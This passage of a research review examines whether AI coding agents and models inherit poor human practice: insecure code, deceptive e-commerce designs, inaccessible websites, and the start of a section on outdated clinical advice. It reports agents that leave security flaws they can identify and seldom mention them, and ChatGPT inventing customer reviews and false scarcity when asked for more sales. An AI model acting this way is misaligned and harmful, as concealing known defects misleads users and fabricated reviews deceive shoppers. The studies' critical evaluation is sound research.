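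Measurement may matter more. The web and C experiments tested whether an attack on each program succeeded, whereas Wu and colleagues relied on a language model to say whether the weakness was present. Elsewhere in the same paper, the six models were poor at this kind of judgement. Their F1 scores, which combine missed flaws and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, were between 0.61 and 0.66. Frequent mistakes by the judge make any real difference between two groups harder to detect. The judge also reported the original weakness in 45% of functions that solved a different problem and followed a corrected example, which is suspicious.

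The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. With 200 functions in each group, chance alone can easily produce a difference of five points, and the largest difference for any model was 5.5. All six differences showed more flaws after vulnerable code, but they aren't independent results because the models saw the same functions. The safest reading is that one flawed example has a small effect or none when the new task is unrelated. The experiment provides little evidence about an agent that is working in a large project and can see a flawed version of its own task.

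### Knowing a standard and applying it

After three of the agents had written vulnerable C and C++ code, Sun and colleagues also asked them, "Review the implementation you just wrote. Does it contain any bugs?" On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases, ranging from 64.2% for Opus 5.5 to 75.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Generic warnings and unrelated bugs didn't count. In a separate copy of the conversation, the researchers asked why the agent had written the code that way, and in 76.5% of cases it said it had followed another part of the project with a similar flaw.

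The agents rarely volunteered any of this. Opus 5.5 mentioned the flaw in its closing message for 11.8% of its vulnerable programs, Opus 5 did so for 5.9%, and the other three agents never did.

So part of the shortfall from professional standards arises because the model fails to use knowledge it already has. The formula suggests that the most probable continuation of a half-finished file is more code like the rest of it, while a request to look for bugs resembles the start of a security review and so draws on a different part of the corpus. The same model can therefore both write flawed code and criticize it accurately. Post-training may add to this if it rewards agents for matching a project's existing code, but the experiment can't separate the two causes.

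The 69.9% figure needs some care because spotting a flaw in finished code may be easier than avoiding it while writing, and a question about bugs is itself a hint. The researchers asked this question only of agents whose code was vulnerable, so they did not measure how often agents would have reported flaws in sound code. An agent's explanation of its own choices may also be wrong, though here the comparison between secure and insecure projects independently supports it.

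The result still matters for choosing a remedy, because a review after the code is finished might be enough where a model already knows that a practice is unsafe. Sun and colleagues recommend such a review, but they didn't test whether the agents would repair the flaws they found.

Better examples in the repository may not be enough either. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) followed agents through several rounds of work on the same project. The agents read 83.6% of the relevant existing code in the first round but only 35.4% in the fifth. Showing them the full source of earlier work barely increased reuse. So even if a team writes a secure password function, the agent could write its own a few tasks later.

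### Learning which sources to trust

Models would copy fewer bad practices if they gave more weight to reliable sources, and there is some evidence that they can learn to. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about famous people, with made-up names in place of the real ones. Separate statements linked each made-up name to a real person, and each statement began with one of two random strings. Statements with the first string always agreed with the answers, while statements with the second never did. The researchers then trained the model on statements about new names, without questions. It learned more from statements that began with the string that had marked reliable ones, although the researchers never told it what either string meant.

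The effect was small, and the data were artificial. The researchers also couldn't explain why, in one test, the model learned even more from statements that began with a string it had never seen before. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a second demonstration by Berglund and colleagues (2023) and suggests that models infer how reliable a source is from whether later training data confirm what it says. Labelling documents by quality during pre-training relies on a similar idea.

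This kind of learning has a serious limitation when common practice is poor, because a source counts as reliable if it agrees with the rest of the training data. If most of the data recommends MD5, a page that recommends bcrypt looks unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way. They also found that when a string was a reliable guide 95% of the time, the model relied on it more than on whether a particular statement fitted the other data. A model might therefore trust an outdated recommendation because it appears in a usually reliable manual.

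Models also have to judge sources that appear in the prompt, and many do this badly. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news outlet had given a different figure. The models were close to chance at changing their answers more for reliable outlets than for unreliable ones, and newer and larger models did no better. An outlet's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy, did find clear gains from some combination of scale, reasoning and post-training, but all the models it covered were still "far from perfect".

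Some of this may again be because models don't use knowledge they have. Earlier studies that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite found that models were moderately good at reproducing human ratings of news sources, and instructing models to, for example, rate the source first improved some aspects of their performance.

Telling a model that a source is inaccurate doesn't always stop the model from following it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), the prompt for a multiple-choice question included another predictor's answer and stated how accurate that predictor was. At 25%, the level of chance, the answer is useless as a hint, and at 0% it should count against the option it names. Two models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, still moved towards the predictor's choice in both cases. Both moved further towards it when the stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%.

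## Insecure code

Coding models still write a lot of vulnerable code when nobody mentions security, but estimates of how much vary widely between tests. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, then a new code-completion tool, 89 scenarios covering 18 classes of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration. About 40% of its suggestions were vulnerable, as Blain and Noiseux (2026) recount in *Broken by Default*.

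The model behind that version of Copilot is long obsolete, but researchers still use the same method. They choose tasks where an insecure solution is easy to write, ask for working code and count the flaws. The resulting rates apply to these risky tasks and don't measure what share of all model-written code is vulnerable.

### The same 80 tasks, year after year

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes how the company, which sells software-security tools, has tested more than 100 models on a fixed set of 80 tasks. The tasks cover four programming languages and four weakness classes, with five tasks for each combination. In each task, the model reads a comment describing a function and writes the code. Both a secure and an insecure version would work, and the request doesn't mention security. Veracode then checks the code with its own static analyser, which looks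 for flaws in code without running it.

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) reports an average pass rate of 56%, compared with 55% in the first report. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) lists GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 next at 62%, while six of the 11 models in that round scored between 50% and 53%.

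These results are from summer 2026. By the end of October, Claude and GPT-6 led the ranking, according to *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026). GPT-5 Mini had already scored 72% on the same benchmark, according to *OpenAI AI models lead secure code generation as rivals stagnate* (Watson, 2025). The 68% score is a small decline from that, a difference of only about three tasks.

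The average conceals an enormous spread:

| Weakness | What an attacker can do | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | Break outdated encryption or hashing | 87% |
| SQL injection | Slip commands into a database query | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | Run a script in other visitors' browsers | 15% |
| Log injection | Add forged entries to a program's log | 12% |

Models have little room to improve on the first two, and making no mistakes there would raise the average of the four rates by only 7.5 points. In October 2025, Veracode reported that models were getting better at these two and apparently worse at the other two, which would also keep the average flat.

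The figures are also not quite consistent. Each weakness has the same number of tasks, yet the four rates average 49%, not 56%. Veracode's averages for models specialised in coding (51%) and general-purpose models (52%) are also below 56%. The groups may cover different sets of models, but a one-point change from one report to the next means little when the published averages differ by several points.

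Pass rates also vary by programming language, and Underhill gives 63% for Python and 30% for Java, although Java's rate has been improving steadily. Veracode suggests that Java's rate is lower because models have learned from millions of lines of old Java code that predate modern security frameworks. This is plausible, but the Java tasks could also be harder, or the analyser stricter with Java.

Veracode argues that public code contains thousands of database queries that paste user input into the command and far fewer safe ones, and that models write what they have seen most often. But by Veracode's own figures, models avoid SQL injection, the flaw these queries create, 83% of the time. Either the safe form is more common in the training data than Veracode thinks, or something else outweighs frequency, such as the written advice in the corpus or later training.

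Veracode has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the kind of analyser it used to get them. A static analyser can flag harmless code and miss real flaws, so the 56% figure is less certain than it looks. Comparisons between models are more reliable because Veracode used the same tool for all of them.

### Compared with answers on Stack Overflow

A pass rate of 56% doesn't show whether models do better or worse than people. Rashidi's comparison, in which models averaged a security score of 0.40 and Stack Overflow answers 0.12, addresses that question more directly. It covers 528 pieces of code for 31 tasks, 411 from models and 117 from people. The models' lead depends heavily on the task, as these Python examples show:

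| Task | What Rashidi's detectors looked for | Stack Overflow answers | Model programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store a password | Slow hash (good) | 1 of 6 | 15 of 15 |
| Check a login token | Check that it hasn't expired (good) | 2 of 8 | 15 of 17 |
| Query a database | Input kept apart from the command (good) | 4 of 8 | 13 of 14 |
| Set up a login cookie | Secret key written into the code (bad) | 0 of 3 | 11 of 14 |
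| Run a system command | Input passed through the command shell (bad) | 1 of 7 | 5 of 12 |
| Fetch an address supplied by a user | No check on the address (bad) | 0 of 2 | 6 of 12 |

Models do well when the safe choice is a call to a well-known library. For example, code that stores passwords needs some hashing function, and `bcrypt` takes no more typing than MD5. Models do worse when a program needs a secret value to be complete, or when safety requires an extra check against a threat that the request doesn't mention.

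The models had learned to keep secret keys out of their code, but they usually did so only when the request was about secrets. When Rashidi asked for code that loads an API key (a password that one program uses to access another), all 12 programs the models wrote read the key from outside the code. When the request was about login cookies, 11 of 14 programs had a secret key written directly in the code.

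One of the programs for fetching an address included a comment that a production version should validate addresses to prevent this attack, but the program fetched the address without checking it.

Rashidi's repair test shows a similar pattern. The models fixed SQL injection in 27 of 28 attempts, where they only had to replace one form of query with another. They did worse when the repair required a new check. They fixed none of three open redirects, which let an attacker use a trusted site's link to send visitors elsewhere, and only two of seven Python programs that let users read files outside the intended folder. But the pattern has exceptions. Rashidi lists password hashing among the reliable repairs, yet outside Python the models fixed only seven of 14 programs that used MD5.

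The comparison includes few human answers. Ten of the 31 tasks have none, so the two overall scores average over different tasks. The two answers about fetching an address are too few to establish what programmers usually do. Many of the answers are also old. One that Rashidi reproduces is written in Python 2, which lost official support in 2020. The comparison therefore shows that models write safer code than an archive of popular answers, but not that they write safer code than today's programmers.

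The detectors search a program's text for patterns, so they can confirm that the program mentions `bcrypt` but not that it uses the function correctly. They also count an obvious placeholder such as "your-secret-key" as a hardcoded secret.

### Missing checks in C

Blain and Noiseux studied flaws that Veracode's four weakness classes leave out. They gave seven models 500 requests each, at temperature zero and without asking for security. One request was for a C function that reads n integers and returns them in newly allocated memory. All seven models produced `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves n times four bytes.

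This goes wrong when n is very large. A 32-bit number can count only up to 2³² − 1 before it starts again at zero. If n = 2³⁰ + 1, then

4 × (2³⁰ + 1) = 2³² + 4, which wraps round to 4

The program reserves four bytes and then tries to store more than a billion integers in them, overwriting other memory. One line rejecting any n above a safe maximum would prevent this.

Blain and Noiseux found flaws in 55.8% of the programs, with rates ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. The rate was 67% for memory allocation and 87% for integer arithmetic. These two categories made up 40% of the requests, and without them the average would have been about 42%, so the overall rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. All seven models were older or cheaper ones, so the result is weak evidence about the best current systems.

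The tool COBALT looks for suspicious code, then uses a logic solver called Z3 to search for an input that would trigger the flaw. Z3 found such an input for 1,055 programs, a little over half of those COBALT flagged. The other findings are based only on pattern matching.

Even a Z3 result proves something about the arithmetic rather than the whole program. In this example, Z3 treats n as any 32-bit number, although other parts of a program might limit n to 100. On an ordinary 64-bit computer, this multiplication uses 64 bits, so n = 2³⁰ + 1 doesn't overflow. Blain and Noiseux ran attacks based on seven selected findings, and six succeeded. They recommend formal verification for all security-critical code that AI writes, and they founded the company behind COBALT, which uses that method.

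Blain and Noiseux attribute the memory flaws to C code on the internet, which they say overwhelmingly lacks the check, so that models have learned to treat the short version as correct. If so, this is a shared error, the kind that low temperature makes more common. The explanation also fits the result that models from five companies wrote the same thing. But Blain and Noiseux don't report how often public C code includes the check, so they haven't tested this explanation.

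The models could often recognise these flaws. In an earlier run with 50 requests and five models, Blain and Noiseux gave 89 programs with Z3-confirmed flaws back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 as vulnerable. Mistral Large caught all 17 of its own, while GPT-4o caught 12 of 18. Sun and colleagues found a similar rate, 69.9%, among much newer agents.

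The same caution applies to both figures because Blain and Noiseux report no results for sound code either, and their request for a security review was a hint that the code might be insecure.

### Agents on real projects

Most of these tests involve writing a short piece of code, whereas coding agents now add whole features to large projects. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called SusVibes from 186 features of open-source Python projects. For each one, they started from the version of the project just before developers fixed a security flaw, then removed the flawed feature. An agent had to write the feature from a description. The researchers ran the project's ordinary tests on the result, followed by security tests based on those that came with the original fix.

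SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working code of any agent. It got 57.0% of the features working, but only 11.8% were both working and secure. In one task, it rewrote the function that Django, a popular web framework, uses to check passwords. When an account has no usable password, the secure version does a dummy calculation so that the response takes the usual time. The agent's version returned immediately, and an attacker could use the difference in response time to find out which usernames exist.

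SusVibes is a poor way to compare agents with people. Every task comes from a feature that a programmer first wrote insecurely, so the original human code would score zero. An agent that gets 12% of the tasks right does better than that code, but the benchmark excludes all the features that people wrote securely the first time.

The agents received a general reminder to consider security, so the results also don't strictly show their default behavior. Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, also asks agents to follow security best practices when it runs the benchmark on newer models. It leaves out 21 of the original 200 tasks because their security tests required details, such as the exact wording of an error message, that no agent could reasonably guess.

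The following results for models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. Results for newer models come from Compagna (2026), *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*. The last column is the second rate divided by the first.

| Tool | Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
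| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 21.8% | 35% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Codex | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |

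As of September 2026, the best of these agents left a security flaw that the tests check for in more than half of the features it got working. *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) reports an uncertainty of two to three points for each score, so the top two are close. The tool a model runs in also affects its score. Opus 4.8 produced working and secure code for 20.7% of features in Cursor, six points more than in Claude Code.

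BaxBench tests whether models can write the server side of a web application from scratch. It covers 28 applications, each in 14 programming frameworks, and runs real attacks on the finished programs. Its first results, from 2025, are for models that are now far out of date. OpenAI's o1 did best, with 62% of its programs working, and the researchers successfully attacked about half of each model's working programs.

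A more recent comparison of single models had similar results to SusVibes. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports tests of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to test. Checkmarx, another company that sells security tools, paid for the study but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

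### Why the studies disagree about progress

Veracode's average has hardly changed, while the best SusVibes result under Claude Code has risen sixfold. Both results can be right because the two tests measure different things.

Veracode reports security separately from whether the code works. It checks that the code compiles, which nearly all of it now does, but code that compiles can still give wrong answers. SusVibes counts code as secure only if it also passes the functional tests, so its score can rise because agents get more features working. This happened between Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, when the score rose from 6.1% to 10.6% but the secure share of working code stayed at about 13.5%.

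Most of the later rise in scores came from writing more secure code rather than more working code. If the share of working solutions that were also secure had still been 13.5% for Fable 5.1, it would have scored about 12% instead of 36.9%. The flaws and their fixes are public, though, so a newer model may have seen more of them in training. Endor Labs removes solutions that it can show a model recalled or copied, but it can't be sure of finding them all.

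Timing explains part of the disagreement. The largest jumps in the table came with Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, while the strongest models in Veracode's summer ranking were from the previous generation. An average over many models, including small ones, will also rise later than the best score.

The choice of tasks can hide or exaggerate progress. Veracode gives equal weight to four weakness classes, but models mostly avoid two of them and mostly fail to avoid the others. SusVibes covers 79 classes in projects averaging 236,000 lines of code, but uses only Python, the language in which models did best in Veracode's tests.

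The measured rate of flaws may vary even more with the detector than with the task. Blain and Noiseux ran other tools on the 250 programs from their earlier run. COBALT found flaws in 64.8% of them, while Semgrep and Bandit, two widely used static analysers, together flagged 7.6%. Neither figure is the true rate, since COBALT may count flaws that no attacker could reach and the other tools clearly missed some real ones.

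Test results for cross-site scripting can differ sharply depending on the task and how the flaw is detected. Models passed 15% of Veracode's tasks for this weakness. In Rashidi's test, all 12 programs that displayed user input on a page used a template that makes the input harmless. Rashidi asked for a complete program in Python, where popular web frameworks provide such templates. Veracode asked for a single function in any of four languages and traced the input through the code. The results are compatible, but quoting either as the rate at which models write this flaw would be misleading.

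### Inherited habits and complete answers

A model may write insecure code because insecure code is common in its training data, or because it has learned to produce complete, working answers and code can work without being secure. Better data should help with flaws learned from the data, but may do little if training keeps rewarding answers that merely work.

The case that models inherit flaws from their training data is strongest where the flaw is an old way of doing something, as in Veracode's Java results. Rashidi's results fit this too. When a request named Spring, a modern Java framework, none of the 12 programs pasted user input into a database query, probably because naming the framework steered the models towards newer code. The unguarded `malloc` may also be inherited, though nobody has traced it to the training data.

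Hardcoded secrets look more like a result of trying to write a complete program. None of the human answers about login cookies contained a key, and Rashidi argues that this is because they were fragments that left configuration to the reader. A program that has to run needs some value for the key. But completeness can't be the whole explanation, because models hardcoded the key in 11 of 14 Python programs and only one of 12 Go programs. The difference may arise because Python tutorials contain more keys.

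Post-training could reinforce the preference for working code, since insecure programs often pass the same functional tests as secure ones, as Veracode points out. Zhao and colleagues found some support for this in comparing two generations of Gemini. With SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro got twice as many features working as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on tasks that all four models in the study solved, the share of secure solutions fell from 30.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 21.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, averaged over three agent tools. These percentages rest on few cases, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 tasks with any one tool. Security can also improve a great deal while the rate of working code stays the same, as it did from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

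The two causes are hard to separate, because people who write tutorials also want a short program that runs. The comment in Rashidi's example about adding the address check in production reads like one from a tutorial. The model may have learned from such examples to mention the defence but leave it out.

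## Deceptive and inaccessible interfaces

A shopping site can process every order correctly and still fall short of professional standards. It may steer customers into purchases they would not otherwise make, or it may be unusable for people who rely on a screen reader, a program that reads pages aloud. Both faults are common on sites that people build, but for different reasons, since deceptive design often makes money and leaving a button unlabeled rarely does.

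### What people build

In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) measured deceptive design on about 11,000 popular English-language shopping sites. An automated browser added products to the cart and continued towards checkout, collecting 13 million pieces of text. Software grouped similar pieces, and the researchers searched the groups for known tricks. They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 sites, or 11.1% of the sites studied. The most common were low-stock messages (632), countdown timers (393) and notices about what other customers were doing (313).

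The true share was probably higher, because this method finds only tricks in the text of those few pages. The figure is also old, since the list of sites dates from August 2018.

Popular sites were more likely to use deception, and 22 outside companies supplied shops with ready-made deceptive features. Both findings also fit the idea that deception is profitable. But the sites may have become popular before they used deception, since a large shop has more staff to add such features.

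Accessibility errors are much more widespread. Every year WebAIM, a US accessibility organisation, runs an automatic checker on the home pages of the top million websites. Ott's *this still not for everyone* reports that 95.9% of the pages had at least one detectable WCAG failure in 2026, compared with 94.8% in 2025 and 97.8% in 2019. The same six kinds of error have dominated since the survey began. They include low contrast, missing labels, empty buttons and images without text descriptions, and Gustafson's *The WebAIM Million* calls them eminently fixable. This looks like neglect, and WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility* criticises how broadly people still accept it.

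The average number of accessibility errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1 in a year, from which WebAIM concludes that the web has become less accessible. Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* notes that the average page also grew by 22.5%, to 1,437 elements. Errors per 100 elements therefore fell from about 4.3 to 3.9. Users meet more barriers on each page, even though developers make slightly fewer errors relative to page size.

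It isn't obvious what a model should learn from this. If only a minority of shops use deceptive designs, a model that always chose the most common practice would avoid them. Nearly every home page has accessibility errors, but most of its elements have none.

### What models put in a shop

In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked four models to generate individual parts of a shopping site, such as a search panel, a cart or a form for cancelling a membership. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3, all now well behind current models. Each model generated 15 types of component six times for each of three versions of the prompt, which gave 1,080 components in total.

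Overall, 55.8% of the components contained at least one deceptive design, and 30.6% contained two or more. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate, at 46.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 60.7%. The prompt also made a difference:

| What the prompt emphasised | Components with a deceptive design |
|---|---|
| Usability principles, such as clear feedback | 46.7% |
| Nothing in particular | 52.5% |
| Business goals, such as maximising sales and time on site | 68.3% |

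The increase with business goals was statistically significant, but the decrease with usability principles was not.

The type of component mattered far more. All 72 banners with current deals contained a deceptive design, as did 95.8% of membership sign-up forms, compared with 5.6% of search panels and 6.9% of order-tracking components.

These rates depend on what counts as deceptive. Chen and colleagues used a scheme that Gray and colleagues published in 2024, which merges 11 earlier lists into five broad strategies and dozens of specific patterns. Four annotators with a background in interaction design applied it. They disagreed a lot at first, so they discussed the difficult cases and wrote a handbook with clearer criteria. The final analysis includes a pattern only if at least two annotators marked it in the same component.

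Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Annotators could give a component several labels, so disagreement between two of them was the share of their combined labels that only one had used. If one annotator marked a manipulative colour and forced registration, and another marked only the colour, their disagreement was 0.5. The final average of 0.82 is high and shows that people who had worked out the rules together applied them consistently, but designers who hadn't taken part might judge the same components differently.

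Some of the labels are debatable. The most frequent pattern was colour psychology, such as a red button meant to create urgency or a green one meant to create a positive association. It accounted for 226 instances, about a fifth of the total. Another 114 involved missing information, often a sign-up form without a privacy policy, although on a finished site the policy might appear elsewhere on the page.

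For other patterns, the annotators relied on the models' explanations. The prompt included a question about what triggers the component to appear, and according to some explanations, the sign-up form pops up after a customer adds something to the cart. If the form also had no close button, the annotators could count it as forced registration. But the question's wording implies that something triggers the component, which may have made the models more likely to describe pop-ups.

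A stricter definition would therefore give a rate lower than 55.8%. It would still include some clear cases, such as cancellation forms that only let users pause their membership.

### Did the models inherit these designs?

If models copy deceptive designs in proportion to how often they appear on real sites, the mix of strategies should look similar. Chen and colleagues sorted the instances that Mathur and colleagues had found into the same five strategies, and the two mixes turned out to be very different:

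| Strategy | Example | Share of instances, models | Share of instances, human sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface interference | One choice stands out and the other is hard to see | 63.2% | 5.6% |
| Forced action | Customers must register before they can continue | 15.3% | 0.3% |
| Social engineering | "Only 2 left in stock" | 14.0% | 91.0% |
| Obstruction | The cart has no way to remove an item | 3.4% | 1.7% |
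| Sneaking | An extra charge appears just before payment | 3.4% | 1.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models are more likely than human designers to steer users through visual presentation. Their comparison with an earlier study of human-designed sites can't support that conclusion, because Mathur and colleagues, who ran that study, analysed only text and left colour and style to future work. Mathur and colleagues recorded 25 cases of visual interference among 1,818 instances of dark patterns, but they could easily have missed a shop with a huge green "accept" button and a tiny grey "decline" link.

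The models had less opportunity to use social engineering. They wrote HTML and CSS, which determine a page's content and appearance, but not JavaScript, which makes it interactive. A working countdown or a live notice of another shopper's purchase needs JavaScript or something similar. Countdowns and activity notices made up 39% of the human instances. Low-stock messages are also unlikely to appear in search panels and sign-in forms.

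The overall rates are also hard to compare. The human rate, 11.1%, is a share of whole sites, while the model rate, 55.8%, is a share of single components, and the annotators looked for many patterns that the crawler couldn't detect. Nobody can tell from these rates whether models are more deceptive than human designers.

All three versions of the prompt told the model to make the component "closely resemble a real-world e-commerce website". Many users probably want that, but it amounts to a request for common practice, so the 52.5% rate with no stated priorities may be higher than the rate for a plain request for a sign-up form.

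The results support only a fairly weak form of the inheritance claim. Models have clearly learned what such designs look like, and they use them without being asked to deceive. But the results don't show that models do so because the designs are common on real sites. The task could explain much of the pattern, since a banner with current deals is supposed to make people buy. To separate the two explanations, the same annotators would have to apply the same handbook to components designed by people.

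### Asking for more sales

An earlier experiment suggests that the goal of the request matters more than any fixed tendency of the model. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) had 20 participants use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, to build a page for a fictitious shoe shop. Each participant first asked for a product catalogue or a checkout with a newsletter sign-up, then asked twice for better results, such as more sign-ups, without saying how to achieve them. The researchers excluded anyone who named a specific design change or used words such as "force".

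Six of the first 20 versions contained a deceptive design. After the two further requests, all 20 did, with an average of five each. ChatGPT invented customer reviews, discounts and low-stock warnings, and often explained the psychology behind them. It gave something like a warning in only one answer, where it wrote that a pre-ticked newsletter box needs careful handling "to avoid negative reactions".

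The explanations suggest that a model could have learned these designs from marketing advice rather than from the code of real shops. Such advice describes urgency and social proof (evidence that other people approve) as ways to increase sales. In that case, removing manipulative pages from the corpus wouldn't be enough. Calling the result a default would also be misleading, because the participants had asked for more sales and got standard techniques for increasing them.

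On these whole pages, which could use JavaScript, the mix was closer to that of human shops. Krauß and colleagues counted 55 instances of social engineering and 36 of interface interference, although Chen and colleagues cite the study as finding interface interference most common. The difference is partly due to definitions, because 18 of the 55 were discounts, a category that Krauß and colleagues had added to the scheme. Still, it suggests that much of the imbalance in the larger study came from testing isolated components.

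Although a whole page has more room for deceptive designs than a single component, 30% of the first versions of these pages contained one, compared with 52.5% of the components in the larger study when the prompt set no priorities. Both teams used the scheme by Gray and colleagues. The instruction to resemble a real shop may explain the difference, or Chen and colleagues may have applied the scheme more broadly.

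Other models behaved similarly in a small follow-up that used five of the participants' sets of prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced two to six deceptive designs per page and Gemini 1.5 Flash produced zero to two, though Gemini sometimes suggested changes without making them.

### Ninety sites built by agents

The evidence on accessibility is more recent. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026), Huq, Haider and colleagues had coding agents build 90 complete websites: 30 course catalogues, 30 meal planners and 30 travel journals with charts. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max in three coding tools. The prompts described the features in detail but never asked for accessibility.

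A script then used each site as a visitor would, for instance by adding a recipe to the meal planner, and three automatic checkers examined the pages along the way. This can catch errors that appear only after a visitor opens a menu or fills in a form.

All 90 sites had accessibility violations, even though 80 of them passed every functional test. On average, 80 elements per site violated at least one WCAG criterion. Low text contrast was by far the most frequent problem, appearing on every site and affecting about 63 elements on average. On 58 sites, assistive software couldn't determine the name or function of some controls.

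WCAG defines the contrast between two colours as

(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Normal-sized text needs a ratio of at least 4.5. On a white background, the grey with the code #777777 has a ratio of 4.48 and fails, while the almost identical #767676 has a ratio of 4.54 and passes. Nobody can see this difference by reading the code or glancing at the page, but it takes a short script to calculate. One bad choice can also spread across a whole site, because developers usually define a colour once and reuse it for dates, captions and buttons.

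Huq and colleagues could read summaries of the agents' reasoning for 81 of the sites, and 39 of these mentioned accessibility at least once, usually in connection with labels or page structure. The agents also spent a lot of effort on testing, with about half of their actions coming after the main work was done, but none ever ran an accessibility check. As with the security flaws that agents could identify when asked, knowing about a standard did not ensure that they applied it.

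More reasoning didn't clearly help. Huq and colleagues gave each site a score of

100 × (1 − (share of elements with violations + share of checkable criteria violated) / 2)

and found no significant difference between low, medium and high reasoning effort. The choice of model did matter: Sonnet 5 averaged 92.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol 84.8. But identical set-ups also produced scores that differed by 6.6 points on average between the best and worst of three attempts, so one site says little about a model.

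The average score of 88 is misleadingly high, because a single unnamed "save" button hardly lowers it but may stop a blind visitor from finishing the task. Three blind testers tried one site of each type and reported between two and ten problems per site. The number of problems they reported didn't rise with the number of faulty elements counted automatically. They reported five to ten problems on the meal planner, which had 15 faulty elements, but only two or three on the travel journal, which had 25. Low contrast probably explains part of this difference, since it doesn't affect someone using a screen reader.

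Agents' accessibility errors are more plausibly inherited from training data than their deceptive designs are. Low contrast and missing labels are also among the most common errors on human-made home pages year after year. This similarity is only rough evidence, because automatic checkers find these errors easily and almost every page has a lot of text. Like many developers, agents may also neglect accessibility because the site seems finished without it.

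### Do models beat human developers?

The 90 faulty sites are not evidence that agents do worse than people. WebAIM found detectable failures on 95.9% of human-made home pages, but it tested less thoroughly, using one checker on one page per site, whereas Huq and colleagues used three checkers on several pages.

Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues (2025), in *Human or LLM?*, made a more direct comparison using ten open-source websites, including those of Django and Flutter, two popular programming tools. A model described each block of the original code, and a separate copy of the model rewrote the block from that description. Neither prompt mentioned accessibility. Suh and colleagues then ran two checkers on the original and rewritten pages and calculated the share of elements with a violation among those that could have one:

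| Checker | Human code | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Accessibility Checker | 42.5% | 34.7% | 34.8% |
| QualWeb | 12.5% | 10.5% | 11.3% |

On average, both models did somewhat better than the human developers. The IBM checker found about half as many contrast violations for GPT-4o as for the developers, and over 70% fewer problems with text descriptions for images. But both models did worse on ARIA, a set of attributes that screen readers use to identify elements such as custom menus and charts.

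The advantage was uneven across sites. Two of them, Flutter and Foundation, account for about four fifths of GPT-4o's lead on the IBM checker. On QualWeb, Qwen2.5-Coder beat the human code on only three of the ten sites, and without Flutter its average would have been slightly worse than the human average. The two checkers also give such different rates for the same pages that neither can serve as an absolute measure.

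The best available evidence suggests that these models wrote slightly more accessible pages than human developers on average, mainly because they handled the basics better. Both models are old, and nobody has repeated the comparison with the agents that built the 90 sites. The ten originals came from active projects with more than 20 contributors each, whose developers probably take more care than those of a typical website. Models might therefore beat the average human developer by a wider margin, but they also had the advantage of rewriting pages that people had already designed.

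## Outdated and non-guideline clinical advice

Clinical advice may be outdated because guidelines have changed, or it may reflect a habit that guidelines advise against, such as prescribing antibiotics for infections that don't need them. A model could learn either kind of advice from its training data, but it could also give wrong advice because it lacks the knowledge. Its mistakes help to distinguish these cases, because a model that has learned outdated advice should give that advice more often than other wrong answers, while one that lacks the knowledge should make mistakes of many kinds.

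Clinicians often have good reasons to depart from a guideline, such as a patient with several illnesses, according to *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026).

### Kidney formulas and race

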